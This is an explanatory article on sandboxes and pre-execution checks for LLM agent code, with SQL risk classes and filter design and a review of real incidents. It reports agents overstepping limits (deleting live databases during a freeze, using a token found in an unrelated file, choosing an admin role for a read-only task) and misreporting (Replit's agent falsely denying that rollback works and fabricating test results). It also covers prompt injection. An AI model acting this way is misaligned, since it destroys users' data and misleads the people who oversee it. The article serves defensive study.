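# Sandboxing and pre-execution policy checks for code generated by LLM agents

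## What agents execute and where it can be stopped

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to take actions as well as produce text. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on software this way, and many of their actions are code, including database queries, operating system commands and small programs for cloud services. They can run this code within seconds of writing it, often with the permissions of the developer who started the session.

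Two kinds of safeguard help protect systems from damage by agent-generated code. Before the code has any permanent effect, a pre-execution check allows it, blocks it or escalates it to another decision-maker. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks, processes and credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) the code inside can reach. The most important credentials are production credentials, which give access to the live systems that users depend on.

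### One action from request to result

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the tests of an invoicing program fail. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex handles a request of this kind. With a check and a sandbox in place, the path looks like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the developer's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends the whole text to the model as a prompt.
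2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to do something. Here it might ask to run the command `pytest tests/invoices`. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, because the command exists only as text.
3. The pre-execution check acts at this point. An approver, which may be a person, a rule program or another model, compares the proposed command with a policy (the written rules for such decisions) and allows, blocks or escalates it.
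4. If the approver allows the command, the harness runs it, and now the sandbox acts. For as long as the tests run, the sandbox refuses any attempt to write to a protected file or open a forbidden network connection.
5. The harness adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop returns to step 2 and ends when the model produces a message for the developer instead of another tool call.

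One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, so a check that takes several seconds or interrupts a person each time soon becomes a burden. A refusal need not end the work. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that returns each denial to the agent, which can then correct itself, so the user doesn't have to decide on every blocked call.

Approval does not have to come at step 3. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes systems that pause before every consequential action, systems that let the agent act but hold the results for review before committing them, and systems that interrupt only on a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation. Caper, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes, runs each shell command in a sandbox whose state it has saved, reports the effects to an approver, and restores the saved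 state if the approver refuses. This still counts as a pre-execution check in the sense above, because nothing permanent has happened when the approver decides.

A developer could also write the policy into the prompt, but this is weaker because the model may misread the policy or fail to apply it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and places the monitor outside the agent.

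A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. In Codex, programs that a command starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit the sandbox's limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. But Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user attaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, must enforce their own limits.

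### SQL, shell commands and serverless functions

SQL is the standard language for relational databases, which store data in tables of rows. This statement removes the customer whose number is 42:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42;
```

A SQL DELETE statement without a WHERE clause removes every row in the table. The database does not treat this as an error. PostgreSQL's *DELETE* manual page describes the result as "a valid, but empty table". SQL is risky because an application, its users and a company's other programs often share the same tables, so all of them lose the rows together. The database also tends to run on a different machine from the agent, so a sandbox on the developer's laptop does little to protect it if the code inside holds the database password.

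A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system which program to start and which arguments to pass to it. For example, `rm scratch.tmp` starts the program `rm`, which deletes the file `scratch.tmp`. GNU's *What is a shell?* describes the shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language, in which users can save a series of commands to a file and run that file as a command. Shell commands are dangerous because they can start any program the user is entitled to run, including database clients and the cloud provider's own tools, and the line may show very little about what the program will do. The command `python3 cleanup.py` looks the same whether the script deletes three temporary files or an entire project.

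Treating all commands alike would either stop ordinary work or let everything through. OpenAI (2026) internally uses rules based on how a command begins. Common harmless commands, such as those that list proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval, while specific dangerous ones need approval or do not run. Such rules sort operations into risk classes, which are groups of operations that get the same treatment because they can do the same kind of harm.

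A serverless function is code that a cloud provider stores and runs whenever a chosen event occurs. On Lambda, the service of this type from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a developer writes a handler and connects it to a trigger. The handler below, in Python, could run each time a customer uploads a photo:

```python
def handler(event, context):
    return make_thumbnail(event["photo"])
```

Unlike the other things agents execute, a function keeps running after the agent has finished. Each time the event occurs, Lambda runs the code under the function's execution role, an identity with its own permissions (AWS, *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role*). The role determines what the function can access, and the limits on the agent's session no longer matter. AWS acknowledges that developers sometimes give a role more permissions than it needs during development,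 and advises them to remove the excess before the function goes live. An approver therefore has to check the role as well as the code.

Agents can choose broader permissions than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when someone at the company asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The company's permission check caught the mismatch.

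### Untrusted code without an attacker

Code is untrusted if the safety of running it should not depend on its author's good conduct. Cloud providers have long had to treat programs uploaded by strangers this way. AWS now puts code from models in the same category, and recommends one of its isolated environments for "user or AI-produced untrusted code". The person who asked for the code did not write it and may never read it, and the request seldom specifies what the agent may do to fulfill it.

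Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began to search configuration files for other access tokens, without asking whether it could use them.
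- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It may, for instance, take a resource for a test copy when other people are using it.
- Prompt injection: someone has planted instructions in material that the agent reads, and these turn it away from the user's task. A file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation".
- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

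Of the four cases, only prompt injection requires an attacker. Overeager behaviour is hard to detect because the action looks like sensible problem-solving and there is no hostile text to find. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, and an approver who can see that a command would delete shared data can reject it without knowing why the model proposed it.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep on harmless requests in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a directory with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the credentials for a production system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the study also deleted the credentials, and a test that checked only that the rubbish was gone would have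 passed all three products.

Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The harness accounts for much of this gap, since the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products.

On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. Without that passage, which real users rarely write, it overstepped 17.1% of the time.

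For these figures, Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a scripted overeager agent crosses a line that a scripted cautious one respects, so every scenario tempts the agent to overstep. *SNARE* (2026), which also builds its scenarios to elicit overeager behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Neither study measures the rate in ordinary use, but both show that a well-meant request is not enough to make the resulting code safe.

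Governments have reached a similar view. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. In a passage that the company TinyFish quotes, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

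### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check can let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. (Statisticians speak of the false-negative and false-positive rates.)

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful and 90 harmless. If the check lets through 2 of the harmful actions, its miss rate is 20%. If it also blocks 9 of the harmless ones, its false-block rate is 10%. A check can reach a zero miss rate by blocking everything, or a zero false-block rate by allowing everything, so either rate means little without the other.

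Harmful actions are usually much rarer than 1 in 10, which raises the share of alarms that are false. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a check with the same detection and false-alarm rates stops 8 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real. A person who has to review every alarm is likely to become less attentive, a problem that Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

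The chance that a check lets through at least one harmful action grows with the number attempted. If the check has a miss rate *m* and its errors are independent, the chance for *n* harmful actions is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a 20% miss rate and five harmful actions, it is about 67%. Independence is a simplification, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying variants of the same action that fall in the same blind spot. Miss rates also don't measure the severity of harm, so a lost scratch file and a lost customer database each count as one miss.

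### How checks and sandboxes divide the work

A pre-execution check evaluates whether a particular action should happen, given the user's request and the policy. A sandbox sets in advance what any code inside it can access, which limits the damage from harmful actions that the check allows.

A sandbox and a pre-execution check cannot replace each other. According to OpenAI, Codex has no network access by default and is typically limited to the current project, which protects everything outside those limits. The sandbox would not prevent the deletion of a credentials file inside the project directory, because an agent needs to be able to change files there, so the check has to catch that deletion. A sandbox still works when the approver has misunderstood a command, but it gets harder to maintain as the work requires more access. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and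 that any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Incident reports show that a failure can happen and how, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Guarantees that follow from a system's design are stronger where they apply. For example, a database account without permission to delete rows cannot delete them, whatever code the model writes, as long as the database software works and its permissions are correct.

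Checks that rely on recognising dangerous code offer no such guarantee, so researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of harmful and harmless actions, and count the errors. *CARE* (2026), which checks individual shell commands, and Caper, which uses trial runs, are both tested this way. The resulting miss and false-block rates apply only to the actions included in the benchmark.

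A trial can give human approvers and an automated check the same task, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. Records from deployed tools come from real work, but a harmful action that the check missed appears in them only if someone noticed it afterwards.

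## Incident reports: agent code that reached live data

Between July 2025 and September 2026, four users of coding agents publicly reported that an agent had deleted live data without being asked to. None reported an attacker. In each case the agent was doing ordinary development work and could reach the live data, either because someone had given it access or because it had found a credential. A fifth story, about a Swedish television season, spread in October 2026 as another such case, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

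### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out and posting about the experiment on social media when the agent deleted a live database. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the deletion to 18 July 2025 (*Incident 1152*). Fortune reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

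The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction, since the agent could still change the database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, so the development environment was not isolated from production data. Fortune does not give the command that deleted the data.

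When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly said that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. According to the AI Incident Database, the false answer delayed the recovery, and the agent had also fabricated test results and data. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's catalogue, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, still describes the data loss as permanent.

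Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them. The separation addresses the cause most directly, because it protects live data even when an agent ignores a freeze.

### PocketOS and Cursor, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

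The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It needed an API token, which authorises a program to give Railway instructions, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted the deletion of volumes. A single web request deleted the volume holding the production database in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

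Press reports disagree on which credential the agent used and on who operates Cursor. Crane's account reproduces the request, which went to Railway with a Railway token, and Railway confirmed this in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that the agent had used an AWS key. Crane also treats Cursor as a separate vendor, with its own documentation and smaller models, and Anthropic as the supplier of the model that Cursor was running. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, described Cursor as a product that Anthropic operates. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* agrees with Crane on both points.

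The safeguards on the agent's side were written rules against destructive actions, both in Cursor's standing instructions and in PocketOS's own project rules. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a git command, so even a program that strictly enforced this rule would have allowed it. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice to the model and that enforcement belongs in the provider's API and its tokens.

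Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab listed four kinds of access. The first three cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project (or a single environment within it). The fourth is for outside applications, with permissions that the user grants individually. PocketOS's token had account-wide access. Abdelwahab conceded that the token page had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to more access than the work required. The two accounts can be reconciled. Narrower tokens did exist, but the first three kinds limit where a token works rather than what it can do there. A token for PocketOS's production project could presumably still have deleted that project's volume.

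Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars for which the rental firms had no booking, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. By 27 April it had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway used backups that it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or disaster, whether or not a customer has set up their own.

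Other customers cannot count on the same recovery. A customer who had lost data to a command run inside the database asked for similar help in a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. According to the reply, the two situations were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots for events at that level.

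Before the incident, Railway customers who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab said the company would also review how it presents the choice of token. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

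### A live database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and the most detailed account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, on the Russian site SecurityLab. To have the agent rework the site's comparison pages, the developer connected it directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and content on its own.

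The agent caused the damage through Prisma, a toolkit for managing a database from program code. Developers use migrations, which are files of SQL commands that run in order, to change a database's structure. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma use a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Each run empties it, then replays all past migrations there to work out what the real database should look like. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

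Prisma therefore treated the live database as disposable. It dropped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them, empty, from a folder of outdated migrations. Almost 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables were not rebuilt at all because the migrations had never included them.

Antipov points out that the agent worked without isolation, a restricted role or manual confirmation. Prisma had one safeguard aimed at agents, which *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes. The toolkit detects when a popular coding agent is running it and asks for explicit confirmation before executing `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes a database. The agent in July used a different command, which routinely empties a database as its first step, without a prompt from Prisma.

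The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. Two days after the deletion, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) presented Prisma 8, which has neither a reset command nor a shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two recorded versions of the database structure, without connecting to any database. Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than of agents. Prisma has an interest in that explanation because it is promoting a new version, but the explanation fits this case well because the company's own manual had warned that the same mix-up could delete all the data. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

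### Deletion through Windows junctions, September 2026

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post was no longer online when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the story on 25 September. The developer had asked the agent to repair software that analyses historical stock option prices. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the work went well, but the agent destroyed the live files while rebuilding a test environment.

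A junction in Windows looks like a folder but points to another folder. When a program clears a directory, it should remove any junction inside and leave the folder it points to alone. The agent instead treated the junctions in the test environment as real folders and followed them into the live working files. It seems to have chosen the right directory to clear, so a person who approved the command might well have seen only the name of a test folder.

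The agent needed no extra credential for this because the developer's session could presumably already write to both places. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, and the file history stored there could not be recovered. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no copy on a remote service such as GitHub. SC Media UK does not report what instructions or permission settings were in force, or any change Anthropic made in response to the incident. This case has the weakest support of the four because it rests entirely on a single deleted post.

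### The television season, October 2026

*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, 15 October 2026) reports that an AI agent wiped a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, five weeks before its premiere. The claim came from unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, who said the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to a production server. There was no working backup of the edit.

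The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found human error, and that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, attributed the problem to a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors are re-editing the season for a premiere in 2027.

Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was already calling the claim disputed on 14 October. A day later, Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) gave TV4's explanation under the headline, but its text still described a deletion by an agent. The coverage does not identify the agent's task or the command it supposedly ran. TV4 is not neutral, but a named official and an investigation are more credible than anonymous sources, so the loss should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence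 appears.

### Which layer would have stopped each case

The table below covers four layers of protection for the four agent cases. A statement filter inspects SQL or shell commands before they run. A limited account lacks the permission that the harmful operation needs. A separate environment lets the agent work where it cannot reach the live data. Backups that the agent cannot reach don't prevent damage, but they limit how much of the loss is permanent. Every entry is an inference from the published accounts, since nobody has replayed the incidents with these layers in place.

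| Incident | Statement filter | Limited account | Separate environment | Backups out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably, if the agent deleted the data through SQL | Yes, without the right to delete live data | Yes; Replit introduced this afterwards | Not needed in the end, because rollback worked |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Not an SQL filter; a command filter only if it recognised the request to Railway | Yes, with a token that could change domains but not delete volumes | Yes, if it contained no production token | Railway's off-site copy saved the data, but only after days of disruption |
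| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Only if it read the SQL that Prisma sent to the database | Yes, but it would also have blocked changes to the structure | Yes, with a copy of the database to work on | Yes for most of the content, which the developer did recover |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Unlikely, because the command probably named only a test folder | Yes, if the account could not write to the live files | Yes, if the live files lay outside it | Yes; a remote repository would have kept the file history |

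The filter does worst because it can block a harmful operation only if that operation passes through it. In the July 2026 case, the agent's command contained no deletion, and Prisma generated the destructive SQL later. Only a filter between Prisma and the database could have caught it.

An account with limited permissions is more dependable, but it can prevent the agent from doing its task. The developer in the July incident wanted the agent to repair the database's structure, which a read-only account could not do. The agent could have done this work on a copy of the database, where the same mistake would have destroyed nothing of value.

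The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted production data. It could do so because a file it could read contained a token for the live system. Replit's fix, using two databases instead of one, would not have helped PocketOS unless someone had also removed that token.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

The largest published collection of incident reports is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera. It draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, AI safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures in live systems. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, select the relevant cases and group them, and the research team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they consider verified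 and relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

The 188 cases should not be read as 188 databases lost to agent-written code. Halamish and Tokarev sort their incidents into three groups:

- 59 cases of weak access control, bypassed safeguards or agents gaining extra privileges
- 22 cases of exposed data or secrets
- 137 cases of real-world damage, of which 65 involved deleted data or code

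The damage group also includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers and a trading agent that lost most of its capital. The three groups total 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference or give an error rate for the sorting.

Cyera has a commercial interest in the findings of its report, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The report recommends controls that act while an agent is working, and the website that carries it also advertises Cyera products such as Agent Guardian and AI Runtime Protection. Many of the individual cases rest on public records, so this interest is no reason to dismiss them, but the totals warrant caution because they depend on what Cyera chose to count.

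Channel Dive reports that StackGen, which sells a platform for running software operations, analysed almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents had wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. Cyera's count of 65 deletions covers a longer period and includes lost source code, but most of the difference probably comes from what each company accepted as a documented case.

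### What incident reports cannot show

Of the 7,246 reports collected, 188 (2.6%) met Cyera's criteria. That percentage is not a failure rate, and none of these counts gives one.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents in companies. More use would produce more incidents even if agents were becoming safer. Press interest may also add to the rise, since after a few famous cases, developers who lose a database are more likely to post about it and journalists are more likely to report on it.

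People also notice a deleted database within minutes, whereas an agent that gives a role too many permissions may cause no visible harm for years. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that companies often hide leaked secrets and excessive permissions, or never discover them. All four agent cases above are deletions, which probably reflects what people report more than what agents most often do wrong.

Even the records of famous cases contain errors, often because they repeat early accounts. Halamish and Tokarev wrote in late May 2026 that PocketOS had permanently lost some data, but Railway had restored it a month earlier. A report in the AI Incident Database dates the July 2026 deletion to early August, although Antipov had covered it on 30 July.

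The agents' own explanations need the most caution. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons and published the answer as a written confession. But a language model has no log of its reasons to consult. It generates an explanation like any other text, from the conversation so far, which by then includes the rules, the damage and an angry user's question. The PocketOS agent's answer opens by quoting an instruction never to guess, then describes the deletion as a guess that only staging would be affected. That may be what happened, or the model may have built a plausible story around the instruction. Replit's agent, which attributed its commands to panic, had also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

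The request that Crane published is much better evidence because Railway confirmed that it received the request and carried it out. The operation and the credential are therefore well established, though the agent's reason for acting is not.

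## By design: sorting SQL by risk and limiting the database account

SQL has a strict grammar and few commands, so a program can read a statement and work out most of what it would do and how much harm it could cause. The database can also block whole kinds of operation, however the agent words them. Published systems often use only one of these methods, although each can catch what the other misses.

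### Five risk classes

Read-only statements return data and change nothing. Data manipulation language (DML) statements change rows, and data definition language (DDL) statements change the structure of the database, for instance by adding a column or removing a table. Privilege-granting statements change who may do what. Splitting DML in two helps, because a statement that changes only the rows matching a condition usually does less harm than one that applies to a whole table.

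Whether anyone can undo a statement depends mostly on transactions. A transaction is a group of statements whose changes the database either makes permanent together (a commit) or discards together (a rollback).

| Risk class | Typical statements | Worst result | Can it be undone? | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | SELECT | Private data leaks, or a heavy query slows the database for everyone | A slowdown ends with the query; a leak is permanent | Run, if the policy permits the tables and columns |
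| DML with a bounded target | INSERT of listed rows; UPDATE or DELETE with a WHERE clause | The wrong rows change or disappear | Yes, until the commit; after that, only from a backup | Run with limits, such as a maximum number of rows |
| DML without a bounded target | UPDATE or DELETE without a WHERE clause; TRUNCATE | A table loses all its rows, or every row gets the same wrong value | As above | Ask |
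| DDL | CREATE, ALTER, DROP | Whole tables disappear, and the programs that use them fail | In PostgreSQL, usually until the commit; some other databases commit DDL at once | Ask, or refuse outside a planned migration |
| Privilege-granting | GRANT, CREATE ROLE | An account gains lasting access and can then do any of the above | An administrator can withdraw the permission, but not what someone did with it | Refuse |

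The last column gives reasonable defaults for a live database. On a scratch database that nobody else uses, a team might let the agent run everything except the last class. TRUNCATE, which empties a table, is in the third row because it does the same harm as a DELETE without a WHERE clause, although many textbooks count it as DDL.

### How a filter assigns a class

A filter that sorts statements this way sits between the agent and the database. It works in six steps:

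1. **Parse the text.** A parser turns the statement into a parse tree, a structure that shows which parts are commands, tables, conditions and nested queries. If the parser fails, the filter should refuse the statement, because the database might still understand it.
2. **Reject multiple statements.** One piece of text can contain several statements separated by semicolons. Each needs its own decision, and a later one might end the transaction that was meant to contain the first.
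3. **Walk the whole tree.** The filter visits every part, including nested queries, and notes each command.
4. **Assign the highest class found.** A statement that reads two tables and deletes from a third counts as DML.
5. **Check the tables and columns.** The filter compares each name with an allowlist, a list of what the policy permits. `SELECT *` requests every column without naming any, so the filter also needs the table's definition.
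6. **Decide.** The filter looks up the class and the tables in the policy, then allows, blocks or escalates the statement.

Suppose an agent proposes to raise the prices of all products from Swedish suppliers:

```sql
UPDATE products
SET price = price * 1.1
WHERE supplier_id IN
    (SELECT id FROM suppliers WHERE country = 'SE');
```

The tree has an UPDATE at the top and a SELECT nested inside its condition. The highest class is therefore DML, and the WHERE clause limits which rows it affects. The statement changes `products` and only reads `suppliers`. If the policy permits both, the filter lets the statement run, with a limit on how many prices it may change.

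### Why the first keyword is not enough

A filter that approves queries by reading only their first word is unsafe for PostgreSQL, because a query that begins with WITH can change data. WITH introduces one or more auxiliary statements, whose results the rest of the query uses like temporary tables. Each of these can be a SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or MERGE, according to Crunchy Data's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page. The main statement can still be a SELECT. The PostgreSQL wiki's *WriteableCTEs* describes one such query that removes every row from a table and returns a number.

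A full walk of the tree catches this because the DELETE appears as a separate node. Other cases need special rules. EXPLAIN normally shows how the database would run a statement, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE actually runs it. EXECUTE runs a statement prepared earlier in the session, so the text of that statement isn't in the tree.

Stored functions are harder still, because a SELECT can call one that inserts or deletes rows. The parse tree contains only the function's name, so the filter cannot tell what the call will do. It can permit a short list of known functions and refuse the rest, but someone has to review each listed function whenever it changes. Triggers, which run stored code when a table changes, cause the same problem for statements that look like ordinary DML.

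### Limits that the database enforces

A filter has to predict what the database will do with a statement, but the database can enforce a limit as it carries out each operation, regardless of how the agent phrased the request or which function made it.

The simplest limit is a read-only transaction. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists what such a transaction refuses:

- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM (which loads rows from a file), unless the table is temporary
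- every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command
- COMMENT, GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, if the statement they would run is on the list

A read-only transaction covers the last four risk classes, and also applies to a DELETE inside a WITH clause or a stored function. However, according to the PostgreSQL manual, some writes to disk can still happen in this mode. Some built-in functions also act on things other than tables, for instance by ending another user's session.

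The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the mode. Read-only mode applies to the transaction, and the account may still have every permission. PostgreSQL transactions are read/write by default, so a session that can start a new transaction can usually write again. The harness therefore has to open the transaction itself and reject any statement from the agent that would end it or change its settings. This is a second reason for the filter to reject multiple statements.

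A restricted role removes the permission altogether. An administrator could create one for an agent that answers questions about sales:

```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON products TO sales_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, placed_on, total) ON orders TO sales_reader;
```

This role can read all of `products` and three columns of `orders`. If the agent requests customers' addresses or tries to delete an order, PostgreSQL returns an error, and nothing the agent writes in that session can change the result.

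The role's guarantee also requires that the role not own the tables, because owners can always alter and drop them, and that it not inherit further permissions from another role. PostgreSQL lets every role call a new stored function by default, and a function can run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's. A role with only SELECT could therefore change data through a function never meant for agents. A read-only transaction would block that change, so the two limits work better together.

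Row-level security restricts which rows a role can reach. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query, update and deletion by that role. An agent that serves one customer can then see only that customer's rows, even if its SQL doesn't filter for them. This works only if the condition is correct and the agent cannot change the value that identifies the customer. Superusers, the accounts with unlimited permissions, bypass the condition, and so do table owners by default.

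Limits on running time and returned rows can reduce database load and the size of a leak. PostgreSQL can cancel any statement that runs longer than a set time, which stops runaway queries. The session can normally change this setting, so the filter has to block such changes. A cap on returned rows applies to each query separately, so the agent can get more data by sending more queries. The cap also does little to reduce load, since the database may have to sort millions of rows to return ten. It doesn't protect against a DELETE, which may remove thousands of rows and return none.

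### A DELETE that matches too many rows

A statement can have a well-formed condition and run under a suitable role and still not do what the user wanted. Models still make many mistakes in SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) puts the best published result on the test set of BIRD, a large benchmark of questions about realistic databases, at 81.67%, which means nearly one question in five got a wrong answer. BIRD tests reading data rather than deleting it, but a condition that returns the wrong rows in a SELECT would remove them in a DELETE.

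Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has tested the checkout of an online shop by placing 40 orders from a test account, number 9001, on 3 March. The developer asks an agent to delete "the 40 test orders from 3 March". The agent remembers the date but forgets the account:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on = '2026-03-03';
```

The shop received 1,312 orders that day, so the statement would delete the 40 test orders and 1,272 real ones. The filter finds one statement, one permitted table and a WHERE clause, so it classifies the statement as DML with a bounded target. A rule that every DELETE must have a WHERE clause would allow it. The agent's database role doesn't block it either, because the agent needs permission to delete orders.

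A row count can catch the mistake. The harness opens a transaction, runs the DELETE and does not commit. PostgreSQL reports `DELETE 1312`. The harness compares this with the 40 orders in the request, sends `ROLLBACK`, and tells the agent that the statement matched 1,272 rows too many. No customer has lost an order, because other sessions never saw the deletion. The agent can then add the missing condition:

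```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE placed_on = '2026-03-03' AND customer_id = 9001;
```

This time PostgreSQL reports 40 rows and the harness commits.

The expected row count has to come from a source other than the faulty condition. If the agent is prompted for the count, it may run a query with the same WHERE clause and answer 1,312. A number in the user's request is better, and so is a fixed limit in the policy, such as 100 rows without approval. Neither would catch a statement that deletes the wrong 40 orders, so for important tables the harness could also show a person some of the affected rows.

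The count also covers only the table that the statement names, so it leaves out order lines that the database deletes automatically along with their orders. A rollback cannot recall an email that a trigger has already caused another program to send. While the transaction stays open, anyone else who tries to change those 1,312 orders has to wait. If a person must decide, the harness should roll back first, request approval, and then run the statement again with a fresh count in case the data has changed. Running the trial in a database branch, a writable copy of the database, avoids the waiting.

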